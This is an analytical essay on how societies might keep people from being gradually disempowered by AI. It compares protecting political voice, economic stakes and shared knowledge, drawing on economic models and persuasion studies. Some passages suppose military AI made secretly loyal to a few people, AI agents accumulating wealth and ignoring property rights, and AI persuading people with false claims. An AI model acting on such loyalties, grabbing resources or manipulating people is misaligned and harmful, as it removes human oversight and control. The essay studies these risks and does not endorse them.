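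The opposite risk is that people keep their political voice but can do little with it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, owners can move their wealth into a less productive use that the state can't tax. If the wealth earns 10 in the taxed economy and 8 outside it, voters can't set the tax above 20% without the owners moving everything. If it earns only 4 outside, voters can go up to 60%. An AI company that could serve the same customers from a low-tax country would be close to the first case. Voters in the country it could leave could then be unable to fund much of an income for themselves, unless their government reached tax agreements with other countries.

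Acemoglu and Robinson add in a later book that democracy lasts when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it. A heavy tax on AI profits can make voting worthwhile, but it would also give owners such an incentive, which makes the choice harder.

### Which parts of voice to protect

A promised income depends on several institutions at once, and each has its own weak point:

| Institution | What people use it for | Possible protection |
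|---|---|---|
| Elections | Removing a government that breaks the promise | Ballots that everyone can use, and paper records that people can recount by hand |
| Legislature | Writing the promise into law and funding it | Its own technical staff and AI systems |
| Courts | Forcing the government to pay between elections | Legal help for people who contest an automated decision |
| Association | Organizing a response when the others fail | A ban on cutting anyone's payments for joining a union or protest |

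Courts and legislatures have a claim to be funded first, because losing them did the most damage in past declines. But association deserves more than the leftover money. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player and set aside the problem of coordination, in which people stay at home because they expect others to. In practice, people solve this problem through unions, parties and churches. The German case also suggests that strong organizations can make a government keep paying even when votes count for little, so association is useful to a planner who doubts that votes will keep their influence.

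The Voting Rights Act required certain states to get approval from the US Justice Department before changing any electoral procedure. Officials had to justify a change before making it, which protects voters better than having to sue after they have lost an election. A legislature could likewise require an independent commission to approve any use of AI in registering voters, drawing districts or counting ballots. Such a requirement lasts only as long as its legal basis, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which states needed approval under the Act.

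**Faster procedures.** An agency can replace its caseworkers with AI in months, while a new law may take years. A parliamentary committee could have the power to suspend an AI system for 90 days while it investigates, and the suspension would lapse unless the full legislature extended it. This works only if the agency keeps enough trained caseworkers to take over. Without them, a suspension would stop people's payments, and the committee would not dare to order one.

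**Citizens' assemblies** are groups of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 abortion referendum, in which about two-thirds of voters supported the change the assembly had recommended. Assemblies can represent people who rarely vote or write to politicians, but a government can ignore an assembly or steer it by picking the experts and the question. An assembly on automated welfare decisions would protect political voice only if it could choose some of its own witnesses and force the legislature to hold a recorded vote on its proposals.

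**AI for legislatures and courts.** A ministry with a good AI system can send parliament a 900-page bill that a member with two aides has no time to read. The member could use another system to list every clause that turns an official's decision into an automatic one. The aides would check the list and a random sample of the clauses left out, to estimate how many the system misses. A judge hearing an appeal could ask for the agency's software and run the same claim again with one fact changed, to see whether that fact decided the outcome. Parliament and the courts should avoid buying from the ministry's supplier, since they would then share its errors and depend on the same company. Kulveit and colleagues warn that officials may need still more AI to review decisions made by AI, so this measure gives legislators and judges time and competence but doesn't restore full human understanding.

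### When voters themselves are the target

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it exposes the state to whatever shapes citizens' opinions. If 100,000 signatures could force a binding referendum within a month, a company with persuasive AI systems would only need to mislead voters for that month. Under a slower system, it would have to keep them misled through committee hearings, two parliamentary votes and perhaps an election.

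A government that controls what AI systems may tell people can protect them from manipulation, but it also gains power over what they learn about the government.

Measures that strengthen voice therefore differ in how much they add to this danger. Better ballots and legal aid add little because they help people use existing procedures, while faster decisions add more. One compromise is to let people stop a handover to AI quickly but require more time to approve one that would be hard to reverse. A mistaken 90-day suspension costs money and annoys claimants, but the effects of mistakenly dismissing every caseworker could last for a generation. For irreversible decisions, a legislature could require two votes at least six months apart, with an assembly's report in between.

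Members of an assembly chosen by lot are hard to influence in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Once they are known, a hundred people are easier to target than a whole electorate, so they would need some of the protections that jurors have. Delay is a weaker defense against influence that lasts for years, such as AI companions that slowly change what their users want from a government.

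## Weigh protecting economic stakes first, and decide the order

Protecting political voice first works only if institutions hold while people use them to repair everything else. The alternative is to start with economic stakes, the things that give people income and bargaining power: work that others need, ownership, and enforceable claims on output. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue for this in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They also want better courts and elections, but expect such reforms to be unstable once the people who run a country no longer need everyone else.

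### Why reform might not last

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because they need those people. People bring in money, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A software company does its engineers' laundry because a rival might otherwise hire them. If AI systems brought in the money, the first of these reasons would disappear. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse of countries that live on oil or minerals.

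A generous government could ignore these incentives, but Drago and Laine doubt it could do so for long, because it competes with other governments. They borrow an example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and co-authors. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron could arm whole armies, and power then spread more widely. If a country that replaced its people with AI became stronger than one that kept investing in them, the second might have to do the same.

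The oil states are weaker evidence for the curse than its name suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both have had a long-serving autocrat who took power in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so a need for taxes can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think such rulers spend according to how threatened they feel, and Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion. This suggests that people without an economic stake can still do well if they can frighten the ruler, but a ruler with automated police would be harder to frighten.

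Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. They think AI would be a stronger curse than oil, because it could also replace soldiers and officials and would never run out. The study's finding supports protecting political voice first. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and treats the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment as political.

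In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel offer a different reason for hope. People might keep power because they can cause damage, even if nobody needs their work. A democracy would then have to spread enough of this power for people to demand a say, but not enough for them to devastate the world. They don't explain how to do that.

### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine propose a program in three parts. The first is to avert catastrophes, for instance by screening DNA orders, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They put this first because they expect frightened governments to respond to a disaster by placing advanced AI under a single authority, which might never give up that power.

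The second part is to spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Small firms could adapt cheap models to their own knowledge and run them on their own computers. More people would stay useful for longer, giving them time to acquire a share of the AI economy. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

The third part is to democratize institutions through measures such as campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures. Governments would also prepare to distribute AI's benefits, perhaps through a public wealth fund or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

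Drago and Laine reach this order by working backwards. Good institutions last only if powerful people have reasons to maintain them, which requires many people to be useful. Spreading powerful AI is safe only once defenses exist. But a legislature would have to pass the ban on AI-owned assets and fund much of the research on defenses, so a planner who waited until the third part to repair a corrupt legislature might never get the first two. The order is therefore better read as a list of what depends on what than as a timetable.

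Drago and Laine concede that diffusion also gives people more time rather than a permanent stake. They estimated that AI would need almost seven years to complete, with 80% accuracy, software tasks that take a person a month. They based this on the research group METR's finding that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every seven months. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If that pace continued, people would have much less time to acquire shares before employers stopped needing their work.

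### Three kinds of stake and how people lose them

People's work protects them only while employers need it. A law can preserve a job by reserving a task for humans, such as by requiring a human judge to sign every ruling, but the judge's bargaining power then comes from a law that the legislature can repeal. Demand for human workers may not be enough either. Drago and Laine point out that parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens may stop funding schools.

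Ownership lasts longer if courts protect it, but most people have little to protect. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorest half keep about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, which may gain little from automation. A planner would have to create a stake for these people rather than defend one. New owners can also lose shares by selling them in a bad year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore recommend that people not be able to transfer or accumulate shares in a scheme that creates such stakes.

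A right to computing power is a less familiar kind of ownership. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving everyone a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or donate. A fixed amount would lose value as chips got cheaper, so the right would have to be a share of total capacity. The data center's owner could also cut people off. Drago and Laine would prefer people to own their computers, though the chips are expensive.

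Transfers are payments from the state, such as a basic income. A government can create them with one law and end them in one budget. It can also let them shrink relative to average income by keeping the payment fixed. A fixed payment equal to a third of average income today will equal only a sixth after average income doubles.

### Whether owners would keep their power

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people could lose control of a fast-growing economy even if they owned all of it at the start. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the wealth and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost most of their power within 100 to 200 years.

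He gives five reasons. The most profitable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and could change again. Investors find it hard to own a slice of everything because much of the growth happens in new companies they can't buy into. Owners also can't capture all the value their property creates. A landlord knew roughly what a farm would yield and set the rent to match, but he couldn't judge what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. AI agents that act for themselves could build up wealth in the same way. Owners' share of the economy then shrinks a little with every round of growth. Finally, managers know more than shareholders and usually control the company in practice, and AI managers would know even more.

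Trammell and Patel give evidence for the second reason. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and usually only their founders, employees and large investors can buy in.

To illustrate the fourth reason, suppose the economy doubles every decade, and each decade AI systems acting for themselves take a fifth of the share that people still hold. After ten decades, people own about 11% of the economy but are about 110 times richer than at the start. This would be relative but not absolute disempowerment, and Millidge himself expects people to live better during the transition.

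Governments could keep the human share from approaching zero by returning some of the AI systems' wealth to people. The human share would settle at 20% if governments returned 5% of the AI systems' share each decade, and at 50% if they returned 20%. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than economic power and thinks welfare states will probably keep paying. So his argument counts against relying on ownership instead of political voice, but not against ownership that voters can defend.

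Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed its comparison with aristocrats. One said the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only surviving families, and that most of the old landowning class is gone. Both may be right, since a family can keep its fortune after its class has lost control of the country.

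Another commenter thought that, without violence, people would probably keep most of the capital if AI systems could reliably do what their owners wanted and still compete with systems that didn't. It would be as if aristocrats had owned most of the capital and also had most of the industrialists working to enrich them. This is a good reply for people who own AI systems, but it would not help people who own none.

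A third objection is that powerful AI systems might ignore property rights. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson makes a related point about Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume that AI comes to dominate while property law stays stable. If he is right, shares would protect people only in futures where AI does much of the work but still obeys the law. That is a reason to give ownership less weight, but any protection that relies on courts has the same limit.

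### Evidence that security makes people more independent

Economic stakes would deserve priority if they also strengthened political voice. The best test comes from Brazil's dry northeast, where local politicians often trade favors such as water deliveries for votes. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022) studied 1,308 households in 425 neighborhood clusters across 40 municipalities. They randomly chose clusters to receive cisterns, which store rainwater from the roof for the dry season.

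The cisterns made people about 3 percentage points less likely to ask a politician for a private favor. The effect was larger among people who had probably been trading votes for favors, and it lasted into the year after the election. Incumbent mayors, who usually have the most favors to give, also lost votes. The drop in requests was modest, but a mayor can't easily take back a water tank. A monthly payment from the town hall might have had the opposite effect.

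A second study followed children near the Eastern Cherokee reservation in North Carolina. The tribe opened a casino in the 1990s and began paying every adult member an equal share of some of the profits, about $4,000 a year on average. Researchers were already tracking 1,420 local children, both Cherokee and non-Cherokee, so Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020) could later match them to voting records. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* found that the payments made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults, while their parents' turnout did not change. If the gain takes a generation to appear, it may come too late for people whose jobs AI replaces this decade.

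Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Hannah Loeffler's *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* found that the dividend increased turnout. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one state with one starting date, when oil money was also changing much else there. Higher turnout also doesn't show that people are independent, since they may vote mainly to protect a payment they can't do without.

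Alaska's government can cut or cancel the dividend, because the state constitution protects the fund's principal but the dividend needs an appropriation every year. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money because of a large state deficit. A state senator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment, but most dividends since then have fallen short of the old formula, even though Alaskans had both a stake and a vote.

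Like the studies of voting rights, all of this evidence comes from places that still needed people's work, so it can't show that a rich automated state would keep providing secure resources.

### The leading proposals and who would control them

Growiec and colleagues compare most of the current proposals in one economic model. Output Y requires machines K, including chips and robots, and thinking S, which humans or AI can do. One version of the model is:

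Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

α sets the weight of machines, and a negative θ means neither input can fully replace the other. In this invented example, α is 0.5, θ is −1, K stays at 1, and AI does all the thinking. The table shows what happens as AI gets cheaper and S grows.

| Thinking (S) | Output | Share paid to owners of machines | Share paid for AI services | Revenue from a 20% tax on AI services | Revenue from a 20% tax on machine income |
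|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 9% | 0.033 | 0.331 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 1% | 0.004 | 0.392 |

Software is easy to copy, so it becomes abundant, while chips and robots stay scarce and their owners collect almost all the income. For this reason, Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on tokens to become ineffective in the long run, though it could reduce inequality in the short run. The token tax that *Position* proposes therefore makes sense as a first step but not as the permanent source of people's income. But Growiec and colleagues' model leaves out market power. A company with the only AI model good enough for some task could keep charging high prices, and the tax would keep raising money.

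The model supports two policies. One is a tax on capital that pays for a basic income and rises with capital income. The other is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the capital itself. Both could produce the same incomes, but under the tax a few people would still own the machines, and they would have a reason to move or hide their wealth and to lobby for smaller payments. Shares, by contrast, grow with the economy automatically.

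Trammell and Patel also want to tax capital progressively, but warn that it can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money in the other. If investments earn 5% a year, the other country will hold twice as much after around a decade. At 100%, it takes less than a year. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues report would make companies contribute to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales, so they would gain little by moving their headquarters. Larsen and co-authors propose that countries cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits, and pay citizens from the proceeds.

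AI companies have made proposals too. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists token taxes and national funds with stakes in AI among the options to explore. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, calls for a public wealth fund and, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), safety-net programs that respond quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman called the paper a starting point. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to it.

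According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, the wealth fund would be nationally managed, partly seeded by AI companies, and invested in both AI firms and other businesses. It matters who could appoint and dismiss the fund's managers, because a president who could dismiss them would control the fund's votes in some of the country's most powerful companies. A fund seeded by AI companies might also make citizens reluctant to support rules that lower those companies' profits.

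Governments have enacted much less. Growiec and colleagues say that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income, although in late 2025 the Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens about $200 each quarter. In July 2025 the US Congress created investment accounts for children, with a $1,000 federal deposit for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into stock funds, and children generally can't withdraw it before they turn 18. Even if a deposit grew tenfold, it would equal only about two months of a typical American's full-time pay.

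| Scheme | Status | What each person holds | Who could cut or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Proposed | A stake in a national fund | The managers and whoever appoints them |
| Universal basic capital | Proposed | Shares that can't be sold | The legislature, subject to the courts |
| Auctioned chip and robot permits | Proposed | A payment | The states that set the cap |
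| Token tax | Proposed | Nothing, unless a law pays out the revenue | The legislature |
| Alaska's dividend | Paid since 1982 | A yearly payment | The legislature and governor, every year |
| US children's accounts | Enacted in 2025 | A personal account | Congress, which sets the rules |

Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so ministers can't use it to reward companies at home, and parliament decides each year how much of it to spend. Norwegians benefit through public services and have no personal share, so their votes are their main protection.

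### Four questions for choosing the order

A planner can choose between voice and stakes by asking:

1. Which loss will come sooner? The planner might compare when strikes will stop working with when elections will stop removing governments.
2. Which loss is harder to reverse? A legislature can restore a cut payment in the next budget. It may take decades to rebuild independent courts, or to buy back companies that a few families own.
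3. Which protection can people build without the other? A fund needs someone to enforce its rules, while a water tank doesn't.
4. Who can cancel the protection? If the person who would gain from canceling it can do so alone, it only delays the loss.

A planner should first set aside any protection that fails the fourth question, because a payment that a ruler can stop at will is little more than a promise (the commitment problem). The planner should then work on the loss that will come sooner, unless the later loss is much harder to reverse.

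The procedure gives different answers for two invented countries. The first has strong courts and millions of office workers whose jobs AI could soon do. The second has weak courts and a government that gets most of its revenue from data centers it owns.

| Question | Strong courts, exposed workers | Weak courts, state-owned AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Which loss comes sooner? | Economic stakes | Political voice, which is already weak |
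| Which is harder to reverse? | Concentrated ownership, while the courts hold | Political voice |
| What can people build alone? | A fund that courts protect | Unions, a press, and private assets |
| Who can cancel a payment? | The legislature, under court review | The ruler |

The first country should put most of its effort into economic stakes, mainly ownership. Its citizens can already sue and vote, so extra money for voice would add less. The government should buy shares early, before AI profits push up their price and while workers can still bargain for them. If the AI companies are foreign, it would have to buy shares abroad or charge the companies according to their domestic sales. The law should protect each person's share as property, so that people can sue if a government takes it. If ministers began to ignore court rulings, the fund would fail the fourth question, and the country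 should protect the courts first.

In the second country, a large dividend would be a shifted burden, because people would depend on the ruler who controls the revenue. He could stop payments to a region that protested. Voice should come before the dividend, but he is unlikely to agree to fair elections. People could start with unions, local newspapers and a demand that the government publish its AI revenue, while the government still needs technicians and police who might refuse to cooperate. Foreign funders could also pay for things that are hard to cancel, such as cisterns, solar panels or savings groups. In Brazil, a similar measure made people less dependent on politicians. Independent economic stakes like these should therefore come first, along with association, and state payments should come last.

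If the ruler offers a dividend anyway, poor people will need the money and should take it. Campaigners can ask for equal payments to everyone under a published rule, which would make it easier to see when he withholds money to punish someone.

### When to protect both at once

In the earlier two-variable example, cutting the persistence of economic loss by 0.2 lowered the growth factor from 1.10 to 0.96. Cutting the persistence of economic loss and of political loss by 0.1 each would lower it only to 1.00, so concentrating the effort on economic loss is better.

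But suppose neither loss recovers by itself, so a and d are both 1, and each causes only a little of the other, so b and c are both 0.05. The growth factor is then 1.05. Cutting either a or d by 0.2 lowers it to 1.01, so losses still grow, while cutting both by 0.1 lowers it to 0.95, so they shrink. This example is also invented, but it shows why to split the effort when both losses last equally long: a loss left alone will keep growing and make the other grow too.

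It also makes sense to do both at once when one law can. A law that creates a public fund could set payments by a formula, forbid cutting anyone's payments for joining a protest, and let citizens elect some of the trustees. Adding these rules later would be harder, because whoever controlled the fund by then would want to keep that control.

Splitting a small budget can also waste it. An election commission with half the staff it needs may be unable to check any district properly, and a legal clinic that closes after a year may abandon clients mid-appeal. A foundation that can afford only one of these should fund it fully and look for a partner to take on the other.

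## Decide how much to invest in shared knowledge

An election commission or a public fund does little for people who don't notice what they are losing. Suppose a welfare agency lets software reject disability claims and has officials sign the letters. Claimants see the signature and assume a person decided. They could sue or vote against the minister, but they have no reason to. People also need to agree on what is happening. If half of a union's members think software is taking their jobs and the other half blame a budget cut, the union will struggle to call a strike.

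For this reason, some researchers would first strengthen collective epistemic capacity, which is a society's ability to find out what is happening, agree on it well enough, and act on it. Most of their proposals would help with finding out and agreeing, but people's ability to act depends largely on the votes, courts and bargaining power they still have.

### Hadshar's argument

In December 2025 Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI could concentrate power in three ways. A few people could seize power outright, for instance by making military AI systems secretly loyal to them. Automation could move wealth to a small group, which would use it to buy influence. And the public could lose track of events, because the world changes too quickly or because powerful people deliberately confuse them.

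Hadshar expects the pathways to combine. In the future she imagines for the United States, elections continue, but AI systems made by large technology companies influence whom the parties nominate. The candidates who offer the best handouts win. Voters, who are getting richer, accept this, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

Since almost nobody wants this outcome, people should be able to work together to prevent it. Hadshar thinks they might fail mainly because events move too fast or because they can't see what is happening. If she had to pick one area to work on, she would pick people's ability to understand events, since improving it would help against all three pathways and other dangers from AI. By contrast, an audit for secret loyalties in a military system would do little about gradual disempowerment.

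She holds this view tentatively. She describes the field as "fairly conceptually confused" and is more confident about broad objectives than about particular projects. Her colleague Tom Davidson gives more weight to power grabs. Besides tools for fact-checking and forecasting, she favors safeguards on governments' use of AI, more transparency about AI companies, and good AI systems for legislators, judges and investigative journalists, but she does not rank these.

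Hadshar made a more detailed case in April 2026 in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a note she wrote in half an hour and deliberately limited to the arguments in favor. She imagines that everyone correctly understands their own interests, and asks which of four ways of weakening a democracy, taken from research by Riedl and co-authors, would still work.

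| Way of weakening democracy | Examples | If everyone understood their interests |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Hard, because the party needs a majority |
| A populist president uses popular votes to override other institutions | Venezuela | Hard, for the same reason |
| The executive grabs power while opposition is weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Possible, if the executive can ignore public opinion |
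| Elites collude | Indonesia, Guatemala | Possible |

Hadshar adds that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. If voters understood how a better-funded Congress would benefit them, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding. She also thinks work on shared knowledge is unusually practical because anyone can build a fact-checking tool without waiting for a law. Such work could still succeed if governments and AI companies turned hostile to regulation.

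### Why the early direction might last

Forethought, the research organization where Hadshar works, argues that good and bad conditions for knowledge each reinforce themselves, because people with good information and tools find it easier to recognize better ones, while people with bad ones find it harder. Cults exploit this when they make members cut off friends who question the group. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of good conditions reinforcing themselves.

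AI adds feedback loops of its own. Errors from early systems can end up in the training data of later models, as Sydney's personality did. Early systems also shape what users expect, and people who get used to careless answers may not pay for careful ones.

Balancing loops oppose this. Propagandists have needed willing helpers, and the more they distort the truth, the fewer people may want to help. People also learn to distrust a source that misleads them. Forethought expects AI to weaken the first restraint by doing the helpers' work, and to change things faster than people can adapt. It thinks there is a decent chance that our ability to understand the world will become much better or much worse than ever before. But it doesn't estimate the growth factor of these loops, so the case for hurrying is plausible but unproven.

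There is also a reason to start early that doesn't depend on the loops. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests that people are more willing to support a new method of finding the truth before they know it will contradict them. For example, two parties might agree to set up an independent AI forecasting office today, while each expects the forecasts to favor its own policies. Once a forecast embarrassed one party, that party would probably want to close the office.

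### When people know and still lose

People can understand their situation and still be unable to change it, just as citizens of a dictatorship may all know that the election results are false. Hadshar concedes that a powerful enough executive could act openly and leave the public no chance to stop it, but asks why people who understood their interests hadn't seen it coming and organized earlier. This is a fair reply while strikes and courts still work. But she also expects strikes and revolts to stop working once AI does most jobs and runs the military, so shared knowledge would help much less if it came late.

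Others may understand and not mind. Hadshar worries that owners of capital could grow so rich that they accept losing political rights. She also makes an exception for cases where concentrated power serves the majority, and the contented voters in her American scenario might think theirs is one. Better information could remind them that their children will have no say either, but it can't make them care about that.

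Tools that help people coordinate can also help people plotting a coup. Hadshar cites research by Singh that treats coups as coordination games, in which soldiers join the side they expect to win. A single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed it had already won. Plotters need secrecy beforehand and a convincing story on the day. Someone choosing interventions can therefore favor tools that make information public, such as a register of who controls military AI systems, over tools for organizing in private. This only partly solves the problem, because protesters sometimes need privacy too.

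*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* raises a more basic objection. Its author, Subramanyam Sahoo, denies that governments neglect slow dangers because they manage their attention badly. He argues that institutions rewarded for responding to visible crises will come to treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it, and will then lose the expertise to contest what AI systems decide. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Adding minimum budgets for important but unexciting problems and ways to contest decisions delays this to 25 to 35 years.

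These dates follow from the loops Sahoo built into his model, so they aren't evidence that real institutions behave this way. Ten extra years could also matter a great deal to people who used them well. Sahoo's own remedies include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, decisions that humans must deliberate themselves, and limits on corporate political speech. Legislators and voters would have to recognize the problem before adopting any of these. His argument is strongest against a plan that funds only information.

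### How easily AI can change minds

Warnings about misinformation have often been exaggerated. Hadshar's interviewer mentioned a study from a few years ago, co-written by Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still got their news from mainstream sources and were harder to mislead than many had feared. Hadshar replied that this would change as people came to rely on AI systems to filter the news.

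Recent experiments make her worry more credible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

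The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and AI moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap.

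The AI systems seem to have won by writing more and replying faster. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied.

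Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The extra generosity had disappeared after about four and a half months. These declines support the six-month gap between votes on irreversible handovers, though a company that talked to the same voters every week could renew the effect each time.

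The results don't directly predict election outcomes. Participants had signed up for online surveys and were paid to stay in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. A one-point shift on an agreement scale also doesn't equal a one-point shift in vote share.

They do suggest that teaching people to spot falsehoods would be a weak defense against AI persuasion. A legislature could instead limit the length and speed of automated campaign messages, but a campaign could still hold a million conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had the best AI, the companies supplying it could favor one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

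### Corrections that people accept

The best-studied way to correct misleading posts at scale is Community Notes on the social network X. Users propose a short note that adds context to a post, and other users rate it. X displays the note only if people from across the political spectrum find it helpful.

The notes work fairly well once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reviews studies that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared, and 62% less spread of misleading posts on average. The odds that users deleted a misleading post also about doubled. In a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

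*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that only about 11.5% of proposed notes gain enough agreement to appear, and that the most active 10% of contributors write about 58% of notes. Requiring agreement probably makes the notes trustworthy, but it also seems likely to block them on the most divisive questions. If a party made "AI is taking our jobs" its slogan, a note about automation could fail because supporters and opponents rated it along party lines.

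AI already writes many of the notes. Since June 2025, X has let users connect bots that draft notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight bots now write half of all notes. In one observational comparison, raters accepted the bots' notes more often than humans' notes, but the bots may have written notes on easier posts.

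Community Notes now depends heavily on its raters, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites earlier work showing that biased raters can manipulate the results. A planner who wants to protect this kind of system should therefore consider who rates the notes as well as who writes them.

People also ask chatbots to check claims. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), X users sent Grok and Perplexity, two AI assistants, more than 1.5 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. On 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

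So the bot's judgments were about as close to a professional's as another professional's would have been. This is encouraging about its accuracy, but experts disagreed with each other on about two posts in five, and a tool can't settle the questions that divide its human judges. The people asking Grok leaned Republican, while those asking Perplexity leaned Democratic. If the two assistants gave different answers about automation, Republicans and Democrats could end up relying on fact-checkers that disagree.

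### Helping groups agree

Some researchers use AI to help people find common ground. In 2024 Tessler and co-authors published a study of one such system, the "Habermas Machine". Participants write down their opinions on a question. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts which ones the participants will endorse. The participants then criticize the draft, and the system revises it.

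*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the statements took account of dissenting views. The preference is modest, but it could matter because AI can mediate thousands of groups at once. The study doesn't show that the statements were wiser or that any government would act on them. The paper also cites the philosopher Volpe's objection that people should deliberate to exchange reasons, and that a system built to produce consensus may get in the way of that.

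*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a more cautious use, in which the system lists what a group agrees on and what it still disputes. This may be more useful against disempowerment. If an assembly agreed, for example, that software makes most of a city's welfare decisions but disagreed about whether this is bad, the city council could stop arguing about the facts.

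*Habermolt* (2026) points out that human attention limits how many people can take part, because participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people who never read the arguments might not know enough to notice when their representative was wrong. A planner should prefer AI that helps people take part over AI that takes part for them, at least for decisions about AI's own powers.

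### Building the tools and getting people to use them

Disempowerment can proceed without any false statements to correct, for example when a ministry stops training caseworkers. People also need to learn things that no one has told them, so tools that monitor developments may help more here than tools that check claims. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools for checking claims, and Hadshar's note adds automated searches of public information.

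| Tool | What it would do | Likely first users | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on any content | Show context beside misleading claims anywhere online | Social networks and web browsers | They have to agree to include it |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on past claims, predictions and promises | Investors and journalists | People with bad scores may attack the tool or sue |
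| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back to its original evidence | Researchers | It may be useful only once it covers a lot |
| Monitoring of developments | Search public records and forecast changes | Journalists, auditors and legislators' staff | Companies and ministries may not publish the records |

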